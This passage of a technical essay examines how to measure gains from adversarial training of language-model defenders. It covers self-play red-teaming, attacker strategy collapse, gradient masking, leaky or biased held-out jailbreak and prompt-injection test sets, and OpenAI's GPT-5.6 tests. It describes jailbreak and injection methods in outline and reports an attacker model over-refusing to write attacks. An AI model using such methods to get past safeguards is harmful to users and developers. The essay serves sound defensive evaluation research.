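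They support the argument by calculating how a small defender update changes the attacker's objective. That calculation doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because in a zero-sum game the attacker's objective is the negative of the defender's. Any update that helps the defender therefore lowers it, even if the two models have no parameters in common. A more informative quantity is the attacker's strength against a fixed copy of the old defender. Let $V(\alpha,\delta)$ be the defender's expected reward when the attacker has parameters $\alpha$ and the defender has parameters $\delta$. If both equal $\theta$, a defender update of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's strength against the old defender by approximately

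$$-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\alpha V,\nabla_\delta V\big\rangle .$$

Training the defender weakens the attacker if the inner product is positive and strengthens it if the inner product is negative. The sign has to be measured because the algebra doesn't determine it.

The clearest evidence that the attacker weakens comes from Liu and colleagues. They sampled 4,527 responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave as the attacker during the second half of training, and found that 1,144 (25%) were refusals to write an attack. If the log counts these refusals as failed attacks, and the real attacks succeed 20% of the time, the logged ASR will be 15%. The refusal rate was 7% for a version of Llama whose safety behaviour other developers had removed, and about 0.1% or less for three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's refusals to its known tendency to refuse too much, which carries over into the attacker's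 role.

Separate weights do not solve this problem if the attacker starts from a model that refuses to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues report that the ordinary Llama model does this, so in their Llama experiments they also start the attacker from a version without the safety behaviour.

La Malfa and colleagues compared an attacker that shares its trained parameters with the defender to one that has its own. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters for each role, while keeping Self-RedTeam's objective and judge. They asked each trained attacker for jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Both attackers faced the same untrained Qwen model in one test and the other method's defender in the second.

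| Attack success rate | 3-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attacker against untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate attacker against untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared attacker against separate method's defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate attacker against shared method's defender | 17% | 18% |

The test against the untrained model is more useful because both attackers face the same opponent. In the other test, the separate method could score higher by having a better attacker, a better defender or both. The results show that the shared attacker finished weaker, but not whether it lost strength during training or just gained less. Sharing may not be the whole explanation, since the separate attackers wrote much longer attacks (for the smaller models, about 233 tokens against 59), and La Malfa and colleagues think length and varied wording were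 key to their success.

Training against a weaker attacker also didn't reliably produce a weaker defender. On jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, the shared method's 3-billion-parameter defender had an ASR of 15.6%, compared with 8.8% for the separate method. At 7 billion parameters, both defenders had an ASR of 15.6%, although the separate attacker had been more than twice as successful against the untrained model. At 14 billion, the shared method did better, with 5.6% against 9.3%.

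Liu and colleagues' best answer to the objection is that Self-RedTeam defenders also resist attackers they did not train with. They tested the defenders against three automated attacks. PAIR uses a language model to revise a jailbreak based on the defender's answers, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by altering and recombining them, and X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Judges other than WildGuard scored the results.

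| Qwen model | PAIR, before and after | AutoDAN, before and after | X-Teaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.7%, 14.8% | 51.8%, 45.2% | 88%, 62% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30.5%, 18.5% | 55.5%, 33.6% | 88%, 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 21.8%, 10.8% | 17.0%, 10.5% | 76%, 66% |

The ASR fell in all nine comparisons, which a decline in the co-trained attacker cannot explain. But some of the gains are small. The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful requests, so the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement amounts to four requests.

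Llama's results support the same conclusion, even though a quarter of its attacker's outputs were refusals. Its ASR on adversarially worded requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. A run can therefore produce a much more robust defender even when its attacker weakens.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues report a fall from 87% to 54% on the WildJailbreak requests. La Malfa and colleagues tested the same original model and a Self-RedTeam version of it, and found a fall from 95% to only 89%.

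A developer can test whether sharing has weakened an attacker by saving copies of it throughout training and running them all against the original defender. If the later copies succeed less often, part of the improvement in the training curve comes from the attacker getting weaker. Counting the attacker's refusals takes even less work, but it will miss an attacker that still writes attacks, only worse ones.

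### Attackers that settle on a few strategies

Self-hardening can also happen when the attacker and defender are separate models. If the attacker relies on one strategy, the defender can push the logged ASR towards zero by learning to resist that strategy. One attack family then has nearly all the weight in the weighted sum, so the log contains almost no information about the others.

In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that training against a single defender often made the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies. They don't report how often this happened or how narrow the class was. To prevent it, they trained against many defenders, ideally ones that resist different kinds of attack, so that the attacker has to look for each defender's weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders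 and then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar collapse in an attacker that they trained against a fixed defender. They used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 published strategies, then calculated the entropy

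$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of attacks that use strategy $k$. The quantity $2^H$ is the effective number of strategies. It equals 5, for example, if the attacker uses five strategies equally often. Training against a fixed defender gave an effective number of 1.9, with 86% of attacks placing the request inside a detailed story or setting. Self-play gave 4.6, and no strategy accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

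This might suggest that a defender which keeps adapting will keep the attacker varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026) tests that idea over 24 attacker updates and finds that adaptation only delays the collapse. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. At each iteration the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and earns a reward only for success. The experiment has three arms:

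- In the co-trained arm, the defender trains on successful attacks after every second attacker iteration.
- In the frozen-defender arm, the defender never changes.
- In the half-step arm, the defender trains as in the co-trained arm but the attacker's learning rate is half as large.

The main measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists indicates how different the attacks are. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between attacks written for request $b$ after iteration $u$. Then

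$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 0.5 means that the attacks for a given request are, on average, half as far apart as they were before training. This measurement uses a separate group of 26 requests, with eight attacks for each. The experimenter ran the same attacks against the untrained defender in all three arms, which also gives a measure of the attacker's strength.

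| Arm | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Half step | 0.995 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

Before training, only 4% of attacks succeeded. The attackers therefore became much stronger against a fixed opponent as they became less varied, so a fall in diversity is not evidence of a weak attacker. The co-trained attacker finished with about half its original diversity and was the strongest of the three.

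Late in the co-trained run, between 83% and 88% of training attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the current defender, while attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had largely stopped using attacks that still worked because another kind worked slightly better. If the defender later learned to resist the dominant pattern, logged ASR could drop steeply even though the defender remained vulnerable to the other attacks.

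The way the attacker learns helps explain this. The training program compares each attack's reward with the average for the 16 attacks on the same request. If four succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the successful attacks more likely, and nothing in the reward encourages variety. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. In the first 12 iterations, attacks that resembled an earlier success also succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest, and this advantage was about the same whether or not the defender was changing. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary the reward or measure how an update changed the probability of particular attacks.

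The comparison between arms is also fragile because each arm has only one run. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then. Longer attacks also account for part of the decline. Adjusted for length, the final ADRs are 0.68 for the co-trained arm, 0.57 for the frozen arm and 0.84 for the half-step arm. Liu and colleagues' attacker had different rewards and private reasoning, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. In both, the attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed defender.

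The most serious limitation for self-hardening is that the held-out test requests were never scored, so the experiment shows that the attacker narrowed but not whether training on narrower attacks left the defender less robust. The experiment is also not an example of a falling curve, because the co-trained attacker still succeeded on 57% to 65% of training attacks in the last four iterations. The defender's updates were small, at about 12 optimisation steps each, and training the defender harder might have produced a different result.

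To distinguish narrowing from a real gain, developers need to measure how often the strategies the attacker abandoned succeed against the final defender. They can save attacks from early in the run, before one pattern takes over, and replay them at the end. If the dominant pattern has stopped working but the older strategies succeed as often as before, the defender has learned to resist only one kind of attack. Low diversity scores can suggest this but can't confirm it, because a defender trained on narrow attacks may still have learned to resist other kinds.

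### Defenders that fit one kind of attack

The attacker need not lose strength or variety for the training curve to mislead. The defender can learn some peculiarity of the attacks it sees, and its resistance will then disappear when someone attacks it differently. The best-documented cases come from image classification, where the training attack was often the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014:

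$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classifier's error, $\theta$ its parameters and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to each pixel. Because $\theta$ appears in the formula, training changes the attack as well as the defender. The network can lower its training error by becoming harder to fool, or by changing its gradients so that the formula produces weak attacks. Shared weights create a similar problem in Self-RedTeam, where the attack also depends on the parameters that the developer is training.

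Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described one symptom, which they called label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Some networks they trained on one-step attacks classified the altered images more accurately than the originals. The attack formula uses the correct label to calculate the change, and the change is regular enough for the network to infer the label from it. When this happens, the logged accuracy doesn't show how well the network will handle an attack that doesn't reveal the label.

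*Gradient masking* is a more general form of the problem. A network masks its gradients when the slope of its error near an image points an attacker in an unhelpful direction, although damaging changes still exist nearby. Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018) that training on one-step attacks can cause this. Their networks resisted one-step attacks calculated from their own gradients but were more vulnerable to attacks calculated on another network and then transferred. To counter this, they added attacks made against other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients.

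Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 figures show a faint sign of the same thing. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the images altered to fool it and 19.6% of those altered to fool the original network. An attacker who knows a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The gap is small and masking may not be the cause, but the gap suggests that the attack on the trained network was not the strongest available.

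The problem was widespread by 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to an attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one partially by adapting their attacks to each defense.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one-step training can work well for many passes over the data and then fail within a single pass, as the defender begins to fit its training attack. Accuracy against the one-step attack remained high, but accuracy dropped to zero against a stronger attack that takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting. It was not visible in the training curve, but a quick test with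 the multi-step attack on a few training images could detect it, so they used such tests to decide when to stop training.

There is less direct evidence of this kind for language models. The obvious candidate is Liu and colleagues' defender with a fixed training set, whose near-perfect training record did not carry over to an outside benchmark. During training it scored higher than the self-play model on refusing when it should, but it did worse on outside tests. On the WildJailbreak requests, the 14-billion-parameter self-play model had an ASR of 27%, against 51% for the fixed-set model. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, the figures were 4% and 12%. A developer who chose between the two by their training scores could easily have picked the less robust one.

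Liu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, but the fixed-set defender may have done poorly on disguised requests simply because it never trained on any. According to their description of the data, the fixed set contained only plain harmful and harmless requests, while the methods with an active attacker also trained on disguised versions. Self-play also gave the model 50% more training examples. When both methods included extra training to preserve conversational ability, their results were closer, with 51% against 37% on WildJailbreak and almost identical scores on DAN.

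In the later rounds of the diversity experiment's co-trained arm, the updated defender favoured the safe answer over the harmful one more strongly than the original model did in all of the last 20 training pairs. By that measure it had fitted its data perfectly, but the same attacker's success rate held steady or kept rising. The defender had learned to prefer safe answers when facing attacks it had already seen, which did little to stop later ones.

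A stronger attack within the same threat model can reveal this kind of fitting. For image classifiers, the attack may take more steps or use gradients from another network. For language models, developers can use a different attack method or train a fresh attacker against the finished defender. If the ASR jumps, the defender had mostly learned to resist its training attacks. The warning is especially clear when an attack with less access to the defender succeeds more often, because this shows that the attacker with more access was using that access poorly.

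Self-RedTeam shows something like this sign. Its defender's harmlessness rate settles near 100% in training, but WildJailbreak requests, which nobody wrote to target these defenders, succeed between 21% and 54% of the time across the five trained models. The comparison is rough because the training figure may include harmless requests, which rarely produce harmful answers. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the co-trained attacker missed many attacks that would have worked.

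## How to build a held-out attack set

How the held-out attacks differ from the training attacks determines what a gain on them proves. A defender that has learned only one attacker's patterns will still do well on held-out attacks from that attacker.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that attacks succeed under a stated threat model. They take a threat model to include a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. Otherwise, the comparison is like setting two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one.

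### What each kind of held-out attack can show

Suppose a developer has trained the email assistant on attacks that one attacker model wrote for a few hundred mailboxes. The table lists ways to choose the test attacks, ordered roughly by how much those attacks differ from the ones used in training.

| Attacks in the test | What a fall in ASR would support |
|---|---|
| New samples from the training attacker | The defender learned more than the individual messages it saw |
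| Stronger attacks from the same attacker | Its resistance extends to attacks that work more often than the training attacks |
| Attacks on new tasks | Its resistance does not depend on the training mailboxes and requests |
| Attacks in a new domain, such as coding | Its resistance does not depend on one type of tool or document |
| New attack families | It resists methods of attack that it never trained on |
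| Attacks from a different attacker model | It has not just learned one model's habits |
| Attacks by people | It resists human attackers working under the rules of the test |
| Attacks collected after training | It resists attacks that nobody could have included in its training |

Each claim holds only for attacks like those in the test, not for the worst case. The order is also approximate, because a person may paste in a template that the attacker model already uses, and that attack would be closer to training than a new attack family from the same model.

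**New tasks.** A test on new tasks needs many different tasks, and a large set of attacks may contain only a few. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses a public collection in which all the attacks in one family make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers therefore built 850 attacks of that type, each with a different request. They also ran the requests without the strings, a useful control because a model may comply with a harmful request even without a disguise.

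Such a control can change how one interprets an ASR. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight openly available models on harmful requests, both plain and disguised with jailbreaks. On average, 11.1% of answers to the plain requests broke the benchmark's safety standard, compared with 18.7% of answers to the jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks added only 7.6 percentage points. Training that made a model refuse more plain requests could lower both figures even if disguising a request helped an attacker as much as before.

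The requests must also be ones the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier jailbreak study. Only one clearly broke the policy the study cited, so a high "success" rate on the ten is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

**New families.** Researchers often test on new attack families by leaving out one family at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers trained the detector four times, each time excluding one of four attack families from both training and validation. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the excluded family, with no false alarms. The detector may have learned what all such attempts have in common, or these four published methods may share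 an incidental feature that ordinary prompts lack. Testing on a fifth method would help distinguish between these explanations.

Human attackers are a hard test when they can work on the defender directly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models read. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep the model's final answer from revealing it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

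The difficulty of a set of saved human attacks depends heavily on which models the attackers were trying to break, so replaying attacks written for a weaker model can be a much easier test. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

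Holding out attacks by date prevents a developer from choosing a convenient split. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests a defense for models that read both images and text. Its developers wrote four of their eleven attacks after finalizing the defense's prompts, so those four could not have influenced the prompts. But all four are delivered through images, while five of the seven older attacks use text, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from the change of medium. To account for this, the researchers also compared only the image attacks from each period.

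### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues used several of these approaches to test GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model they trained on attacks from GPT-Red. They ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by average success. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the test.

They also held out one dataset of tasks from each broad domain, such as web search or function calling, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands to complete a programming job. In an automated repeat of the public competition, GPT-Red attacked each model in a copy of the competition's scenarios and could try drafts on the model first. Finally, they replayed human attacks from the competition.

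All of these tests use indirect prompt injections, which reach the model through a web page, file or tool. The last row of the table comes from separate tests in which the attacker messages the model directly.

| Test | What OpenAI kept out of training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | Over 50% resisted |
| New datasets | One dataset from each domain | Over 50% resisted |
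| New domain | Agentic coding | Over 50% resisted |
| Repeated exercise | The competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human attacks | The competition's attacks | None succeeded |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | The attacks in the test | 95.9% resisted, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The best result in the first three rows was 89%, so about one attack in ten still defeated the model or was scored as a failure for some other reason. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and noisy scoring sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

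Those three tests are probably the best evidence of a gain, because they follow one model during training and use attacks or tasks it had not seen. They show that training on weaker attacks can improve resistance to stronger ones, and that the improvement extends to coding tasks, which OpenAI left out of this part of the training. The results are also much less favorable than the figure in the accompanying announcement, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

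The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. People wrote the attacks in 2025 against older models, and most of those in the competition's benchmark targeted weaker models. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of the full benchmark, even though Dziemian and colleagues had selected 44 of the attacks for having beaten Opus. The organisers also gave OpenAI the data on attacks against its own models and open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues describe the human attacks as held out, but outsiders cannot check whether any of them reached the training data.

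One person inspected the only apparent success among the human attacks and found that the judge had misclassified it. That is a reasonable check, but developers should also inspect a sample of the attacks that the judge marked as failures. If they inspect only successes, their corrections can only lower the attack success rate (ASR).

The repeated exercise used GPT-Red, a strong attacker. According to the announcement, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while the human contestants broke it in 13%. But GPT-Red also wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so an ASR below 4% shows only that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red in new scenarios. A different attacker might succeed considerably more often.

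The comparison with earlier models may also favour GPT-5.6. GPT-Red trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5, and its training ended before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. Part of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) could therefore come from its attacks being tuned to the older models.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to put higher-priority instructions first, but had not used attacks from its strong automated attackers. The two models also differ in their other training and in general capability, so we can't tell how much of the 90.7-point difference comes from adversarial training. The test also doesn't hold out a whole attack family, since GPT-Red writes attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning too, and GPT-5.6 very probably saw some of them in training.

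The repeated exercise also lacks a baseline model that was not trained against GPT-Red. It begins with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI first used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or with GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The exercise can therefore show progress between releases but not the total effect of the method.

To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, and run both on the same tests. This would be expensive for a model of that size, though a smaller model would still give useful evidence.

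OpenAI trained the models, wrote most of the attacks, chose the tests and scored the results. The results may still be correct, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it held out and which results influenced its decisions during training.

### Attacks selected because they worked

If developers fill a test set with attacks that have already worked, some of them, as in the pools of successful attacks used in training, will have worked by luck and will fail on a second try. Using the runs that selected the attacks as the "before" measurement can therefore create a large false gain.

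If 1,000 attacks each succeed 30% of the time against the original model, about 300 will succeed on a single run. If only those 300 are kept, the original model's attack success rate (ASR) from that run is 100% by construction. If training changes nothing, both the original and the trained model will have an ASR of about 30% when the kept attacks are run again. Comparing the trained model's new score with the original model's first score would therefore show a false gain of about 70 points.

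Real attacks vary in strength, which reduces the bias without removing it. Let $p$ be an attack's probability of success on one run. Among attacks that worked once, the expected success rate on a second run is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\mathbb{E}[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

If half of the attacks succeed 10% of the time and the other half 50%, the average is still 30%, but the selected attacks will succeed about 43% of the time when rerun, so the false gain is 57 points. It disappears only if every attack either always succeeds or always fails.

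The competition's benchmark, for example, contains only successful attacks, up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, and the organisers could judge each attack only once per model during the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on the same models, many failed. Against the Claude and GPT models, attacks succeeded again at a rate of 50% or somewhat higher. A company that treated the original successes as a 100% baseline and ran the attacks only on its new model could therefore report a gain of up to about 50 percentage points without improving robustness.

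The remedy is to select attacks using one set of runs and then measure both models on fresh runs. In the example with 1,000 equally effective attacks, the selected attacks would succeed in about 30% of fresh runs against both the original model and an unchanged successor. If training had halved the success rate, the comparison would show a fall from 30% to 15%. Without the fresh baseline, the developer would report a fall from 100% to 15%.

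Ranking attacks by strength has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer runs each of the 1,000 equal attacks five times and splits them into a stronger and a weaker half. By luck alone, the stronger half will average about 47% success on those runs and the weaker half about 13%. On fresh runs, both halves will average about 30%. The split for GPT-5.6 used repeated trials, which reduces this error, but the stronger half was probably still somewhat weaker than its ranking suggested. This need not inflate GPT-5.6's gain if all of its scores come from runs that weren't used for the ranking.

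Fresh runs correct some selection bias, but not the bias from choosing attacks that beat one particular model. Suppose two equally robust models are each vulnerable to 300 of the same 1,000 attacks on every run, but their weaknesses are unrelated, so only 90 attacks work on both. If the developer keeps the 300 attacks that beat the first model, the attack success rate will be 100% against that model and 30% against the other, however many fresh runs are made. Keeping the attacks that beat the second model would reverse these rates.

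Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. In this example, the first model faces direct attacks and the second faces transfer attacks, so their ASRs measure different things. The same can happen after adversarial training, because an update may change which weaknesses a model has without reducing their number.

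A developer can avoid this by using a third model to select attacks, then testing both versions on them. Another option is to collect attacks against each version and report results on the two sets separately. Maple and colleagues take the first approach, and their rule excludes from testing any model that helped write or tune attacks.

The rule failed once, when one attack method used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts and a compressed version of the same model was among the eight under test. It had also helped the researchers choose attack settings. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the tests, and they warn that the tested model may look more vulnerable than it is. They calculate that removing the affected attack would not change its grade. In the next version of the benchmark, they plan to match models by their parameters, since the two copies had different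 names.

### How training information leaks into the test

Attacks that never appear in the training data can still be too similar to it. This is called leakage, and it makes the test seem more different from training than it is.

Removing exact duplicates does little to prevent leakage, because paraphrases and attacks built from the same template remain. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each text. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so an attack with one different word would remain in the set.

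They later searched the successful attacks for near-copies, using an embedding model to link any two with a similarity above 0.8. The largest group that worked across several scenarios contained 63 attacks, all from one contestant. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

If a developer randomly assigned 80% of the attacks to training and 20% to the test, about 50 of these 63 would be in training and 13 in the test. Resisting the 13 would mostly show that the defender had learned the template. Splitting by scenario would not solve the problem either, because the same template appears in half of the scenarios.

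It is safer to group related attacks first and then assign each whole group to either the training set or the held-out set. Automatic similarity scores are only a starting point, since a thorough paraphrase or a translation can score below any reasonable threshold. Developers should also group attacks by author, template and strategy. If they cannot tell whether two attacks belong together, it is better to keep both in the same set, even though this leaves fewer independent groups for the test.

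Two attacker models may write similar attacks if they started from the same parameters or trained against the same defenders. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and earlier OpenAI attackers supplied training attacks for previous releases. Most of the direct-injection tests for GPT-5.6 come from this line of attackers, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that model-written tests are closer to what their training procedure produces.

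It helps to record which model wrote each attack, where that model's parameters came from, which defenders it trained against and which judge rewarded it. A test attacker that differs from the training attacker in all four provides much better evidence of robustness than a later version of the training attacker.

Once an attack set is public, other developers can train on it, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks private for this reason, but they built them from harmful requests in a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. A model could have learned to refuse those requests without having seen the jailbreak versions. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, also has a private official set, which the researchers intend to draw on in future.

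A held-out set also loses its value when developers use it to make decisions, such as which checkpoint to keep. Suppose they save 20 checkpoints of a defender during training, all with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and run each on 200 held-out attacks. Each measured ASR has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 15% on average, so reporting that score gives a false gain of about 5 points.

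Versions from one run tend to fail on the same attacks, which makes the bias smaller. Still, the score used to select a version is a poor estimate of how that version will do on new attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' main Llama result has this weakness because they chose the training round with the lowest held-out ASR.

The same happens less visibly when a developer reads the failures on a held-out set and writes new training data to fix them. Although no test attack enters the training data, the set has influenced training and is no longer independent evidence. Plotting a held-out score throughout training does no harm if nobody acts on it, but few people could ignore a sudden drop.

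### Splitting the attacks into three parts

Developers need some held-out attacks to guide training, so they can divide the collection into three parts and reserve one for the final measurement.

| Part | Purpose | Who may read the attacks | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Updating the defender | The training team | Throughout training |
| Development set | Choosing settings, versions and when to stop | The training team | As often as needed |
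| Sealed test set | Measuring the gain to report | People outside the training team | Once the final version is fixed |

The development set should differ from the training set in the same way as the test set does. For instance, if the claim will be about new attack families, the development set needs families that appear in neither of the other two sets. Otherwise the team will tend to choose the model version that best resists familiar attacks. With 12 families, a team might assign eight to training, two to development and two to the test set.

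Two families are a small sample, and one of them may be unusually easy. Leaving out each family in turn tests the defender on all of them, but with 12 families it requires training the defender 12 times. That is practical for a small detector but usually takes far too much compute for a large language model. A developer who can run only one split should at least choose the test families at random and report the ASR for each family.

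Attacks also need to be tuned on prompts that are separate from the test prompts. Maple and colleagues tried different settings for each attack method on about 15 development prompts, kept the settings that worked best, and excluded those prompts from the final results. If they had tuned the attacks on the test prompts, luck in choosing the settings would have inflated the measured ASR.

When training ends, the people who hold the sealed test run it on the original and final defenders, using the same judge, the same attempt budget and fresh runs for both. They give the training team only the overall results. If the team needs to see individual failures to fix them, those attacks move to the development set. The transcripts also need protection, because a company that trains on its stored conversations could accidentally train its next model on the sealed attacks.

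Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the results. Maple and colleagues therefore publish their methods and overall scores but let only authorised auditors see the prompts, answers and scoring records. A developer could do the same, ideally with auditors who can confirm which attacks it sealed and when.

### Renewing the test set

A sealed test becomes less useful over time as attackers invent new methods and some of the material leaks. The defender may also become so good at the old attacks that its score can hardly improve. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that its latest model scores above 97% on several of the company's indirect-injection benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

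Replacing the whole set would make the new results hard to compare with the old ones. The organisers of the public competition hope to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. That would supply fresh attacks, but a lower attack success rate in a later round could mean better models, scenarios that are harder to attack, or less skilful contestants.

A workable rule is to replace half of the sealed test at each release and leave the other half unchanged. The developer runs the previous and new models on all the attacks. In the following invented example, the previous model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on both halves at the last release.

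| Part of the test | Previous model | New model | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged half | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| New half | 45% | 28% | 17 |

Without the rerun, the developer might compare the previous model's 30% on the removed attacks with the new model's 28% on their replacements and conclude that the gain was 2 points. The new model is in fact 17 points better on the new attacks. The developer can use the unchanged half of the test to compare several releases and the new half to measure robustness to current attacks.

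The two gains need not be equal, but a persistent difference deserves investigation. If the gain on the unchanged half is much larger in release after release, its attacks may have leaked, or the developer may have gradually fitted its models to them. The developer should then retire that half too. Testing one release on both the old and new versions of the attack set keeps the record continuous, and the retired attacks can move into the development set.

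This rule works only if the previous model is still available. A developer should therefore keep a copy of each released defender, along with its system instructions and settings, for as long as it wants to use that defender in comparisons.

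## Whether gains carry over to unseen attacks

The gain on held-out attacks is easier to interpret next to the gain on the training attacks. Let $S$ be the population of attacks used in training and $U$ a population of unseen attacks. The *transfer ratio* is

$$T=\frac{G(U)}{G(S)}.$$

If training lowers the ASR by 40 percentage points on the training attacks and by 10 points on unseen ones, $T$ is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means nearly all the gain carried over. A negative ratio usually means training made the defender more vulnerable to unseen attacks.

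We can't tell from a high ratio why the defender resists unseen attacks, because the defender may simply have become more likely to refuse in general. The most informative experiments change only the training attacks, a control that OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6 lacked.

### Harder training on one kind of attack

Early comparisons of this kind used image classifiers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers on eight kinds of attack at various strengths, then tested them on attacks left out of their training. These included simulated fog and snow, elastic warping and changes to the data in a compressed image file.

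A change of size 8 means something different for fog than for pixel values, so raw accuracies aren't comparable across attacks. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the best accuracy they could reach by training on the same attack. For a model $M$ and an attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)},$$

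where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack and ATA is the best accuracy from training on $A$. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained for that attack. The average over six unseen attacks is called mUAR.

The table shows classifiers trained on the standard attack of the time, which can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The last column is calculated from their gains over the ordinary classifier in the two scores.

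| Largest change per pixel in training | Score on the training attack | Mean score on six unseen attacks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 | – |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
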